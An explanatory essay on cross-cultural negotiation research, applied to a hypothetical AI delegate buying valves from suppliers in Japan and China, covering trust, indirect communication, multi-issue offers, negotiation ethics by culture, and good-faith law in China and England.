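They expected Indians to trust less in negotiations because India is a "tight" culture, with strict norms that many people are ready to enforce. People who can rely on family and community to keep others in line have less need to judge whether strangers are trustworthy, but a negotiation has few agreed rules to enforce. Sikorski and Albrecht give more weight to corruption and weak public institutions in explaining low trust in regions such as Latin America. The explanations are compatible, and under either, it makes sense to bring a stranger into a circle of people who can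 hold him to his word before discussing money.

In a survey of about 200 MBA students, the Americans scored 4.50 and the Indians 4.17 on a seven-point scale of trust in negotiations. Both groups had much the same idea of what trust means. The difference in scores was modest, but the later differences in behaviour were larger.

Next, 78 American and 56 Indian managers negotiated in pairs with someone from their own country. One played a television station buying the rights to rerun a cartoon series, and the other played the film company selling them. The number of reruns mattered more to the buyer and the timing of payment more to the seller, which left room for logrolling. Afterwards, 75% of the Americans could say which of these mattered more to the other side, compared with 31% of the Indians. The American pairs created $4.02 million of joint value on average, and the Indian pairs $3.43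 million.

For the last study, Gunia and colleagues recorded 25 pairs from each country playing the same game, and coders classified what the negotiators said. Questions and answers about priorities and preferences made up 55% of the coded American speech, while offers and arguments for the speaker's own position made up 35%. For the Indian pairs, the figures were 34% and 59%. Joint value was $4.22 million for the American pairs and $3.29 million for the Indian pairs, and the difference in what they said statistically accounted for this gap. Pairs in both countries did better when they asked and answered more questions.

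These results are stronger evidence that sharing information leads to joint gains than that trust leads to sharing information. Managers who trusted less did argue more and make more offers. But trust did not reliably predict how much they asked and answered questions, and the case for two days of dinners depends on that link. In the second study, the managers in one of the two Indian groups happened to know each other already, yet they neither trusted each other more nor reached better agreements than the strangers in the other group. With 28 Indian pairs in all, this comparison can't rule out a benefit from acquaintance, but it suggests that merely having met is not enough.

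All these negotiations were between people from the same culture. Gunia and colleagues suggest that wary negotiators could also reach a good deal by revealing their priorities through offers that cover several issues at once, rather than through conversation.

### What the time is spent on

The purpose of the preparatory stage differs by region. According to Brett and Mitchell, Latin American managers use it to find out whether a potential partner shares their values. In the Middle East and South Asia, managers want to see whether the partner respects values that differ from its own.

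The evidence suggests that the relationship a negotiator needs to build in Osaka is less personal. Sikorski and Albrecht class East Asia, like the West, as a high-trust region where business relationships are mainly professional and people judge a partner by its competence. But the survey answers they compiled show that East Asians trust foreigners considerably less than they trust their own neighbours, while Westerners make little distinction. A Japanese manager told Brett and Mitchell that it was quite difficult to judge a company's competence before meeting its people. So the sales manager in Osaka may well want a long preliminary exchange about how the Chicago firm inspects its parts and plans its orders. A delegate that asked about her children instead, assuming that Asians care about relationships, would probably misjudge what she wanted to discuss.

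Trust also carries risks. Sikorski and Albrecht cite work showing that people who trust a partner may miss warning signs they would otherwise notice. They also discuss a study of Chinese negotiators in which trust in the other side's reliability was associated with less deception, but affection may have made deception about facts more acceptable. A buyer who becomes friends with a supplier should still inspect the goods.

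### Whether people repay an AI's trust

Most of this research assumes that both negotiators are human. If the Chicago firm leaves the early stage to its AI delegate, the supplier has to decide whether to deal honestly with a machine.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. The American data came from an earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). Each participant played one game, once, for a small sum of money, and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI.

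In the Trust game, which resembles the valve problem, the first player can either stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by not cooperating.

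| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | USA, with a human | USA, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player in the Trust game chooses whether to repay the first player's trust or take advantage of it, as a supplier does once a buyer has been open with it. Americans repaid a human's trust three times in four, but an AI's only one time in three. Suspicion does not explain the difference, because 83% of the American second players had expected the AI to cooperate.

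An AI delegate that trusts the other side gains on average only if more than 43% of people repay it, because 30 is 43% of 70. It would have earned about 39 points a game with the Japanese participants but about 24 with the Americans, less than the 30 it could have had by trusting nobody.

After the game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, about the same as those who had exploited a human. Americans averaged 0.7 for exploiting an AI and 1.5 for a human. Karpus and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Japanese participants exploited the AI less, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, and guilt reported after the game doesn't show what caused participants' choices.

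People in Japan may also exploit machines. Japanese second players cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with a human, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference that small. There is stronger evidence that the countries differ in the Trust game, but the difference between them in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be due to chance.

The experiment was also very different from a business relationship. Participants did not expect to meet the other player again, and no person received the AI's points. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to care about the outcomes of its decisions much as people do, which may have made them treat it more like a person. In fact, it chose at random whether to cooperate, at the same rate as people in the same role had. The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, more than a year before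 ChatGPT's release gave most people their first conversation with a capable AI.

An experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, Spain, came closer to the situation of an AI negotiating for someone. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. Participants cooperated with the agent as readily as with humans in one-shot games, but less than with humans in games with several rounds. The researchers compared participants' choices with what they expected their partners to do, and found that participants were more inclined to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate if that partner was an artificial agent, even though it acted for a real person.

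This is a problem for building relationships by machine, because a relationship consists of repeated dealings. It also means that the firm can't count on the supplier's sympathy for the people in Chicago. PsyPost's news report *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) covers another study, in which trust suffered when people knew that a language model was acting for someone else. Hiding the delegate behind a human name would be dishonest, and the sales manager in Osaka would be building a relationship with somebody who doesn't exist. If she found out, she would have good reason to doubt everything else.

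### Conversation, promises and favours

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found more encouraging results in *Playing Against the Machine*. In their laboratory experiment, 234 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds without knowing which would be the last. Most of them played against the language model GPT-5.2. Without chatting, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with the model once before play began, the rate rose to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

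Some participants played against another person instead, and also chatted before every round. They cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who faced the AI, although this gap had largely closed by the end. The most common strategy against a person was to copy the other player's last move, whereas against the AI it was to cooperate regardless. The model almost always opened by cooperating and was rarely the first to stop, so participants may have concluded that they didn't need to watch it.

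These players had a single issue to agree on and knew exactly what cooperation meant. A supplier deciding whether to reveal its production costs has a harder problem. Still, the experiment shows that people can keep up cooperation with an AI that talks to them and keeps its word. An earlier study, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), also found that about 60% to 80% of participants committed to cooperating and did so when their partner, human or AI, proposed cooperation and kept its promises.

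Being agreeable is not enough, however. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people interacted with AI agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 punished a partner who had let it down, and kept doing so for longer than people did. People probably respect a machine more when exploiting it has consequences. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took for machines.

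Favours are closer to guanxi than promises are, because the person who grants one gives something up now for an unspecified return. Suppose the Osaka plant rushes 500 valves in April. Osaka loses 20 points and Chicago gains 60. In June the plant is overloaded and Chicago accepts a delay, so Chicago loses 10 points and Osaka gains 50. Each concession alone leaves the side that makes it worse off, but over the two months Chicago gains 50 points and Osaka 30.

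In *Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would enter such exchanges with simple scripted agents. They recruited 269 Americans and 146 Indians online to play five rounds of a game in which players trade coloured chips to move across a board. In the first and third rounds, the agent proposed a trade that favoured itself. Some agents asked for this as a favour, with phrases such as "I'll really owe you one", and others said only that the deal seemed acceptable. In the second and fourth rounds, half of each kind returned the favour, and the other half made another offer that was bad for the participant.

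Both Americans and Indians gave the highest ratings for trust and fairness to the agent that asked for a favour and then returned it. They trusted an agent less if it made equally generous offers without mentioning favours, or if it made a promise and didn't keep it.

Based on the results of Gunia and colleagues, the researchers had predicted that the Indians would trust the agent less than the Americans did, but they trusted it more. Mell and colleagues suggest that people who trust institutions more readily than individuals may class software with institutions. But none of the participants played against a person, so the study can't show that Indians trust machines more than they trust people.

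After the agent broke its word, the Americans accepted fewer of its offers. The Indians kept accepting offers at about the same rate, even offers that left them worse off than refusing would have, but they too rated the agent as less trustworthy. A delegate that took continued agreement as goodwill would not notice that it had damaged the relationship.

### Who should do the work

There is a strong case for sending a person. The 21 managers whom Brett and Mitchell interviewed again during the pandemic agreed that it was almost impossible to build trusting relationships with new partners by video, and a delegate that exchanges written messages offers less than video does. A visit from Chicago is also convincing partly because a manager who spends three days in Osaka gives up three days of other work, which a firm would not do for a supplier it meant to drop next month. A delegate can chat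 with 500 suppliers at once for almost nothing, so its patience and interest in the sales manager's work are weak evidence of how much the firm values her. A delegate also has no classmates who could introduce it and no face of its own to lose if the firm breaks its word.

But much of what keeps a relationship going is routine. Somebody has to remember that the plant rushed 500 valves in April and return the favour in June, answer promptly, and warn when a payment will be late. People forget these things or change jobs, but an AI system with a lasting record can keep track of them. The experiments with favours and promises suggest that people respond when a machine behaves this way.

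The two arguments apply to different stages. For a large order from a new supplier, a manager with authority in Chicago should make the first contact, through a mutual acquaintance if possible, and tell the supplier that the delegate will handle the daily business. For a $300 order of gaskets, neither side would want a visit. Nobody has tested whether trust in the manager carries over to the delegate he introduces.

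To do its part, the delegate needs a memory that outlasts a single negotiation and the authority to return favours. Without these it should not write "we owe you one", because nobody in Chicago would know about the promise. It should also be careful with apologies. Sikorski and Albrecht describe research which found that Americans take an apology as an admission of responsibility, while in Japan it acknowledges someone's trouble, and people often apologise for things they did not cause. If Chicago has to change an order, the delegate can write that it knows this makes extra work for the plant, which is true and meets much of the Japanese expectation without admitting fault.

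When nobody can travel, the firm can start with a small deal. A Saudi manager told Brett and Mitchell that his company had liked an investment but could not meet the people behind it, so it put in part of the money and kept the option to add more after a meeting. A Japanese manager who couldn't visit a site in Taiwan asked a Japanese company he trusted, which had staff there, to go instead. The delegate in Chicago could propose a trial order of 200 valves, pay for it on the agreed day, and let the sales manager in Osaka judge the firm by that.

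## Indirect communication and what it tells the other side

If the trial order goes well, Chicago and Osaka will still have to agree on price and delivery for 10,000 valves. Many negotiators leave the other side to infer which of these matters more to them instead of saying so, and a delegate that reads only their literal words will miss part of what they tell it.

The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall gave the best-known account of this difference in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, most of the information is in the situation or in what the people involved already know, while in low-context communication most of it is in the words. Messages fall on a continuum between the two. "The usual terms, please", sent to a supplier of ten years, is near the high-context end, and a forty-page contract with a stranger is near the low-context end.

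High-context messages can be rude, and they can be exact. A buyer who answers a quotation with three weeks of silence may be refusing it, and rudely, while "Thank you for your careful quotation. I'm sorry, but we can't accept $12" is polite and leaves almost nothing to context. "The usual terms" is exact if both firms know it means payment in 30 days and shipment from the port of Osaka. "A good price and fairly quick delivery" is vague, because no knowledge of the relationship would turn it into figures. A delegate is often an outsider that may have the last year's emails but not know what the two managers agreed over dinner, so it may be unable to tell whether a message is exact or vague.

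The British sociolinguist Basil Bernstein drew a very similar distinction more than a decade before Hall, in work on social class. *From Class to Culture* (Oliver, 2016) explains that Bernstein thought people leave things unsaid when they can take each other's intentions for granted, and spell them out when they can't. If so, we would expect the sales manager in Osaka to write more explicitly to a new American customer than to the factory next door, whatever the custom in Japan. Hall himself observed that Japanese speakers sometimes switch to a pointedly explicit style.

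### The ranking of countries

Hall also applied the distinction to whole cultures, placing the Japanese, Chinese and American Indians towards the high-context end and Americans, Germans and Scandinavians towards the low-context end. Textbooks and training courses have repeated versions of this ranking ever since, but it is based on little systematic measurement. Hall wrote for general readers and gave few details of his methods. Oliver also objects that Hall treated each nation as having one style and paid little attention to differences of class, region or gender.

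Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed the research that relies on such rankings. They found that most of it classified countries on inadequate evidence, that results often contradicted each other, and that the rankings were flawed or at best very limited. Some surveys do agree with Hall. In one survey of American, Chinese and Korean managers, the three groups differed on 15 of 16 questions, and the Americans had the lowest context score overall. But the questions also covered responsibility, commitment and attitudes to new situations, so the score reflects much more than how explicitly people speak.

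The evidence on Japan is also old. Baber, in *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation*, notes that much current advice dates from the boom of the late 1980s and the years just after it. Writers still cite a 1988 book that relies on three anecdotes about how Japanese businesspeople negotiate with each other. Baber surveyed 80 Japanese managers in 2013 and 2014. One respondent wrote that organisations still react in the old Japanese way, while more individuals now react in a Western style. The delegate in Chicago may meet both styles in one negotiation if the sales manager writes frankly but her company decides slowly.

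### Asking questions and reading offers

Negotiation researchers have applied Hall's idea more narrowly, to how negotiators learn each other's priorities, and this use has better support than the ranking. Negotiators can ask and answer questions, or they can make offers and infer the other side's priorities from the pattern of offers.

Brett and Crotty describe a study that compared two ways of exchanging information in a negotiation: questions and answers, and offers. The researchers classed 102 pairs from Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand as high-context, and 89 pairs from Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States as low-context. The low-context pairs exchanged more questions and answers throughout the conversation. The high-context pairs exchanged more offers in the first three quarters, and the low-context pairs caught up only in the last. With either method, pairs that began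 to exchange information in the first half achieved higher joint gains.

Early offers went with higher joint gains in 20 Japanese pairs but lower joint gains in 20 American pairs. Exchanging information before the first offer showed the opposite pattern. The researchers' explanation is that Japanese negotiators use an early offer to start learning about the other side, whereas for Americans the first figure tends to become an anchor that limits the rest of the discussion. Baber notes that the data date from the late 1990s.

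Offers may not fully replace questions. *Culture and negotiation strategy* (Adair, Brett and colleagues, 2004) compared negotiators in France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States. The cultures with the highest joint gains either shared information directly or combined direct and indirect methods.

### What three offers from Osaka suggest

Suppose the rush at the Osaka plant has ended, though nobody has told the delegate, and Chicago is now running short of valves. The delegate has asked for $9.00 a valve and delivery in two weeks. The supplier makes three offers in turn.

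| Offer | Price | Delivery | Share of the price gap conceded | Share of the delivery gap conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12.00 | 10 weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Second | $11.90 | 6 weeks | 3% | 50% |
| Third | $11.85 | 4 weeks | 5% | 75% |

Each offer is better for Chicago than the last on both issues. But the supplier has moved only 15 cents out of a possible $3.00 on price, and six weeks out of a possible eight on delivery. Negotiators who concede rationally give up more on the issues that matter less to them, so delivery probably matters less to the supplier than price. If the parties had discussed price alone, the delegate could have learned from the offers of $12.00, $11.90 and $11.85 only that the supplier was reluctant to go lower.

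The inference could be wrong for several reasons. The sales manager may not have the authority to go below $11.85, in which case her firmness on price isn't evidence of what the company wants. She may have conceded on delivery because the delegate kept mentioning it. Another customer may have cancelled an order between the two offers, making faster delivery easier than it was at first. The percentages also depend on Chicago's opening demand. If it had asked for $11.00 instead of $9.00, the same 15 cents would have closed 15% of the gap. And even if the supplier can easily deliver in four weeks, three may be impossible because the steel takes three weeks to arrive.

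The delegate can test its guess with two offers that are equally good for Chicago. If each week saved is worth 15 cents a valve to the firm, $10.60 with delivery in two weeks is worth as much to it as $10.00 with delivery in six. If the sales manager prefers the first, saving four weeks costs her company less than 60 cents a valve. If she prefers the second, it costs more, and the delegate has misread the earlier offers. She can say which is closer to what she needs without accepting either.

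### Offers from people who trust less

Reading offers is most useful when the other side won't answer questions, and wary negotiators have good reason not to answer. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) examines whether wary negotiators must settle for poor agreements. A multi-issue offer proposes terms on several issues at once, such as "$11.90 and six weeks", while a single-issue offer covers only one.

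The researchers first combined the results of 25 papers, covering 1,728 pairs, and calculated how strongly the use of each kind of offer correlated with joint gains.

| Kind of offer | All samples | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-issue | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Single-issue | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| The two not counted separately | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

Pairs who made more multi-issue offers achieved higher joint gains. This association was still 0.31 after Yao and colleagues controlled for direct information sharing and competitive behaviour. Single-issue offers were associated with lower joint gains in the West but had almost no association with them elsewhere.

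The correlation might also arise because pairs who are already close to a good agreement are more inclined to combine issues. That is probably not the whole explanation, because in older experiments, negotiators allowed to make only multi-issue offers did better than those required to settle one issue at a time. A more serious problem for a firm that buys abroad is that only two of the samples with data on multi-issue offers came from intercultural negotiations. The correlation in those two was 0.14, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

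In another study, 96 Chinese senior managers negotiated in pairs over the rights to a cartoon series, the game that Gunia and colleagues had used with Americans and Indians. Beforehand, the managers had rated statements such as "most people are not honest" on a seven-point trust scale. On average, 44% of their offers covered several issues, and this share was about six percentage points higher for each point lower a manager scored on trust. Managers who made more multi-issue offers also better understood which issues mattered most to each side, and pairs with a better understanding of this created more value.

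But only some managers learned from the offers. Yao and colleagues had also tested whether the managers tended to reason analytically, judging things by their separate features, or holistically, looking at how things relate to each other and their surroundings. Making more multi-issue offers went with a better understanding of the priorities among holistic reasoners, but not among analytic ones. An analytic reader of the offers from Osaka might conclude that $11.85 is too high and four weeks is nearly acceptable, whereas a holistic reader would notice that the supplier held firm on one and conceded on the other.

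Early offers in the recordings rarely contained a useful trade. Managers usually began by asking for what suited them on every issue, and offered trades only after rejections forced them to decide what they could give up. A delegate should therefore not expect its first multi-issue offer to succeed, and should not abandon the method if that offer fails.

The researchers then varied trust directly in an experiment with 138 Chinese students, who negotiated three issues in pairs for 15 minutes, online and without video. Some read that a questionnaire had shown their counterpart to be honest. The others read that their counterpart had answered some questions honestly and embellished other answers, making it impossible to judge how trustworthy they were. The share of offers that covered several issues was 19 percentage points higher among these warier pairs. Joint gains were practically the same,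 at 4.65 for the warier pairs and 4.66 for the trusting pairs on the study's scale.

Some pairs succeeded by working out each other's priorities. Others found good agreements by trial and error, proposing one combination after another until the counterpart accepted. Trial and error was easier than it would be in most real contract negotiations because each issue they could trade had only nine options. An AI delegate can produce combinations faster than a student can, but the sales manager still needs time to read them.

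Yao and colleagues assigned trust at random but let the students choose their own offers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that wariness leads people to combine issues than that combining issues creates value. The managers and students were all Chinese. Holistic reasoning is common in China, so people elsewhere may learn less from the same offers.

### Losses in mixed pairs

*Negotiation behavior when cultures collide* (Adair, 2001) describes an experiment in which the Japanese adopted the American habit of direct questions and answers when negotiating with Americans. Joint gains were still lower, and the Americans still did not understand the priorities of the Japanese. This is evidence against an obvious explanation for the low joint gains of Brett and Okumura's American-Japanese pairs, that one side asked questions while the other made offers.

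The study that compared offers and questions across eight cultures also included 45 mixed pairs, in which Americans negotiated with people from Japan or Hong Kong. These pairs too relied on questions and answers, but apparently couldn't turn what they learned into good offers. This fits Brett and Okumura's finding that mixed pairs made less use of the information they had. A delegate might help, because it can record every answer and check each draft offer against that record.

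Communication is unlikely to be the only cause. Brett and Okumura found that the Japanese did not see an alternative deal as a source of power the way Americans did, so a buyer who mentions another supplier may not get the reaction he expects. The Americans were also more self-interested, and the two sides may have stopped negotiating too soon because they were pursuing different goals. Imai and Gelfand (2010) add that people are generally less willing to cooperate with outsiders, and cite an early study in which negotiators were more competitive with people from other cultures than with people from their own.

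Two studies published in 2012 examined how American and Chinese negotiators come to understand a situation in the same way. In the first, 294 people played the cartoon game and rated, before and after it, how strongly ideas such as price, competition and the relationship with the other party were connected. At the start, competition was more central in the Americans' answers, and the relationship was more central in the Chinese participants' answers. Partners' answers became more alike during the negotiation, with the average correlation rising from 0.20 to 0.33, but answers in mixed pairs were less alike to begin with.

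Whether pairs reached a shared understanding depended partly on personality. People with a high need for closure, who dislike uncertainty and want definite answers, changed their view of the negotiation less, and their pairs reached less shared understanding and lower joint gains. Concern for face had the opposite effect, perhaps because people who care how others see them pay closer attention to the other side. Both effects were stronger in mixed pairs. In the second study, 55 pairs negotiated a robotics contract, and about a third failed to agree. Pairs with more concern for face were more likely to reach agreement, especially if they were mixed.

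These studies linked concern for face to better agreements by comparing individuals, including Americans. This is compatible with the finding that students in China bargained harder than students in the United States, because that was a comparison between countries. The researchers measured concern for face but did not vary it, so the studies do not prove that it improves agreements. The Chinese members of the mixed pairs were also living in the United States and negotiating in English, so they already had practice dealing with Americans.

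The results suggest that a delegate should be careful with deadlines, because time pressure raises people's need for closure. If the delegate says in every message that Chicago needs the valves by March, the sales manager may become less willing to revise her first impression of what the firm wants.

### When the supplier "will consider it"

Suppose the delegate proposes $10.00 and four weeks, and the sales manager replies, "We will consider it." She may mean that she will discuss the offer with the plant and answer on Thursday, or she may be refusing it and expecting the Chicago side to understand that.

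If the sales manager has refused and the delegate takes her literally, it will tell the purchasing manager that an answer is on its way. Two weeks later he will have no valves and won't have approached another supplier. The sales manager may wonder why her counterparts in Chicago ignored her refusal.

The delegate can also make the opposite mistake and see a refusal that she didn't intend. It might apply the general rule that Japanese people refuse indirectly, and raise its offer to $10.30. On 10,000 valves this costs the firm $3,000, although the plant may have been about to accept $10.00. A delegate that relies on Hall's ranking is especially likely to make this mistake with a Japanese manager who writes plainly to foreigners. An AI tool that drafts her emails could also change how direct she sounds.

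Asking is usually cheaper than guessing. At 15 cents a valve for each week, two wasted weeks also cost Chicago $3,000, while a one-day delay to ask costs about $214. Waiting loses the $3,000 if she has refused, and raising the offer loses it if she has not, so asking has the lowest expected cost unless the delegate is more than about 93% sure of one reading. This assumes she will answer clearly, which depends on how the delegate asks.

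Asking "Was that a no?" would force her into the open refusal she may have been avoiding. The delegate could write instead: "Thank you. If other terms would suit you better, we'd be glad to hear them. If you need time, when should we write again?" She can name a date if she is still considering the offer, or propose other terms if she is not. If she does neither, the delegate should tell the purchasing manager that it doesn't know whether she has refused.

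### Multi-issue offers as a default

A delegate can make multi-issue offers without first deciding what kind of communicator the sales manager is. She can ask questions about the offer or send a counter-offer, whichever she prefers, and the delegate will learn something about her priorities either way. Because the parties settle no issue on its own, they can still trade one against another later. The similar correlations in Western and non-Western samples also support making multi-issue offers by default.

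Multi-issue offers also reveal less of the delegate's principal's confidential information than a frank account of Chicago's needs would. They still reveal some, because the supplier can study Chicago's concessions just as the delegate studies Osaka's, and may have software that does so systematically.

The right moment for the first offer seems to depend on the counterpart. Yao and colleagues warn that an early multi-issue offer may shock people who trust the other side and expect to exchange information first. In the comparison of American and Japanese pairs, early offers helped only the Japanese. The delegate could begin by asking what matters most to the supplier, and send two alternative offers in its next message even if she has not answered. This gives a counterpart who likes to talk first the chance to do so, and delays the offers by only a day or so for one who doesn't.

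All these studies tested people, and the results may not apply to a delegate. A person who gives way on delivery usually does so because delivery matters little to them. A language model might instead make equal concessions on every issue by default, which would mislead a supplier who took them as a guide to Chicago's priorities. The sales manager may also not look for meaning in a machine's offers.

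An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning delegates to make multi-issue or single-issue offers to people in several countries, some of them bargaining for a foreign principal. After each round, the researchers would ask both the delegate and the person what the other side cared about most, and compare their answers with the actual priorities. They would also need to measure subjective value, because a person who has had to read twenty combinations of price and delivery may sign a good contract but not want to deal with the firm again.

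## Which ethical rules differ between cultures

The delegate can send Osaka two well-chosen offers in courteous English and still wrong the supplier by falsely claiming that a competitor has quoted $9. Surveys make it hard to tell whether negotiators everywhere would object to that claim, because they mix what people think is permissible, what they say they would do, and what they do. A buyer may disapprove of bluffing and expect to bluff anyway, but then decide not to.

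### Approval and conduct

Most of the surveys use the SINS scale (Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies), which Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) introduced in *Extending and testing a five factor model*. They had MBA students rate 30 deceptive tactics for appropriateness, and then used factor analysis, a technique that groups items people tend to rate alike. The finished scale has 16 tactics in five categories. For the valves, they would include:

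- traditional competitive bargaining: opening at $6 while expecting to pay $10, or pretending to be in no hurry
- false promises: offering a bigger order next year, knowing that there won't be one
- misrepresentation: inventing a rival quotation, or denying a true fact that weakens one's case
- attacking the opponent's network: trying to get the sales manager fired, or undermining her boss's confidence in her
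- inappropriate information gathering: paying a friend, or giving the supplier's staff expensive gifts, to learn its lowest price

The category names don't fully describe what the categories contain. Traditional bargaining includes pretending to be in no hurry, which is a deception. Two of the four misrepresentation items concern lying to one's own company about the talks, so a country's average for misrepresentation is a poor guide to what people there think they may tell the other side. A delegate that lied to its principal in this way would betray it, whatever the custom in the counterpart's country.

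Approval of such tactics only moderately predicts their use. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister (2010) asked graduate students about 18 of them for *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences*, and some weeks later had 33 pairs negotiate a property lease by email. The students' approval of the tactics correlated at 0.70 with how likely they said they were to use them, but at 0.49 with the number they used, so approval accounted for about a quarter of the variation in use. The students used misrepresentation of information most, although they rated it only 3.85 out of 7, compared with 5.94 for pretending to be in no hurry.

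At least one party used a questionable tactic in 31 of the 33 negotiations. The coders defined these tactics broadly, counting any factual claim that went beyond a student's briefing, such as an invented growth rate. Some students may have thought of this as playing their part. But working adults behaved similarly in *Truth or consequences* (Fleck, Volkema and colleagues, 2013), which reports that most of 230 Brazilian professionals at a large financial institution used at least one of seven such tactics in an online negotiation.

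The gap between how appropriate people consider a tactic and how likely they are to use it may also vary by country. In *A Comparison of Perceptions of Ethical Negotiation Behavior*, Volkema (1998) found that Mexicans and Americans differed both in this gap and in how appropriate they considered 17 tactics. People in two countries could therefore approve of a tactic equally and still behave differently.

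### Agreement on haggling, disagreement on gifts

In *Personality Effects on the Endorsement of Ethically Questionable Negotiation Strategies* (2019), 258 Canadian and 170 Chinese business professionals rated all 16 tactics on a five-point scale. The two groups' ratings were closest for ordinary haggling. The Chinese professionals approved more strongly of the tactics in every other category, even after the researchers controlled for personality.

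| Category | Canada | China | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.10 |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 2.41 | 2.95 | 0.52 |

The difference on information gathering is medium-sized. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Canadian about 64% of the time. Chinese respondents accepted information gathering more than any other category, which the researchers connect with the gifts that guanxi relationships require. But the Chinese average is still slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average Chinese respondents objected less than Canadians rather than approving.

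The Chinese group was older and included more women, and earlier research found that older people and women usually apply stricter standards. Groups more closely matched by age and gender might therefore have differed more.

*Business ethics in Canada, China and Taiwan* (Xiao and Ma, 2015) surveyed more than 600 business students and found that those from mainland China and Taiwan were more accepting of questionable tactics than those from Canada. Mainland China's political system is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wealth may be part of it. Volkema's (2004) nine-country comparison found that both cultural values and income per head helped to predict how people rated some of the tactics.

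*How SINS ful Are You?*, by the mediator Pollack, summarises what Robinson and colleagues found among 762 MBA students. Western Europeans accepted the tactics in four of the five categories more readily than the other groups did, while Americans and Canadians were stricter than both Western Europeans and students from the Pacific Rim. The differences between cultures should therefore not be reduced to a contrast between an honest West and a devious East. The students were all taking the same course and may not have been typical of their home countries, but these figures give a delegate no reason to relax its standards for "non-Western" counterparts.

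### Foreigners and strangers

Most of these surveys did not specify the other party's nationality. Cambridge Judge Business School's *More or less ethical* (2015) describes an experiment in which Yu Yang, David De Cremer and Chao Wang varied this nationality. They asked 389 Americans and 421 Chinese to imagine selling excavators for a company that would make a loss without the sale. The buyer was either "Justin Adams" in the United States or "Jia Liu" in China. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use each of the 16 tactics.

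| Participants | Buyer from their own country | Buyer from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 4.06 | 3.92 |

The Americans became more willing to use the tactics against a Chinese buyer, especially false promises and improper ways of getting information. The Chinese became slightly less willing to use them against an American, though the overall drop was only marginally significant. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.31 points to 0.92, so an estimate based on domestic surveys would have overstated the difference in how they would treat each other.

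The researchers suggested that stereotypes may have played a role, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants. An American who expects a Chinese buyer to cheat might plan to cheat too. But the experiment did not test this explanation and measured only what people said they would do.

The Americans treat foreigners worse than compatriots, but the Chinese do not. The Chinese result is unexpected because people are generally less cooperative with outsiders, and Sikorski and Albrecht cite research in which members of collectivist cultures compete harder with outsiders. One possible reason is that Jia Liu was a stranger too. Rivers (2009), in *Negotiating with the Chinese*, found that Chinese negotiators considered questionable tactics less appropriate when they had a relationship with the other party. They may distinguish mainly between acquaintances and strangers,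 wherever the strangers come from. If so, the Chicago firm's introduction to the valve maker in Wenzhou would protect the firm from some questionable tactics as well as make him more willing to deal.

### What the law expects

Suppose the Chicago firm has already chosen a supplier but has its delegate keep negotiating with another company to get a price it can use as leverage. The other company spends $5,000 on drawings and a sample.

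If that company is Chinese and Chinese law applies, it may be able to recover its loss. Article 500 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, makes a party liable for losses it causes by negotiating maliciously while pretending to want a contract. The article also covers giving false information, deliberately concealing important facts, and other conduct contrary to good faith.

In England the company would probably get nothing for the pretence alone. The leading case is *Walford v Miles* (1992), in which the owners of a photographic business agreed to stop talking to a rival buyer and then sold the business to that buyer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to enforce any duty to negotiate in good faith. Lord Ackner reasoned that each side may pursue its own interest and withdraw when it likes, and that a court could not tell whether it had done so for a proper reason.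 The disappointed buyers did receive £700 for a misrepresentation, since English law gives a remedy for false statements of fact that induce someone to act. (Many American courts take an intermediate position. They impose no general duty to negotiate in good faith, but they enforce one if the parties have agreed to it.)

The two systems differ on insincere negotiations. They also differ on silence, because English law rarely requires a party to volunteer facts. They are much closer on false statements. Inventing a rival's offer can also bring liability in the United States, where a Massachusetts court in 1952 allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had done so to get a higher rent.

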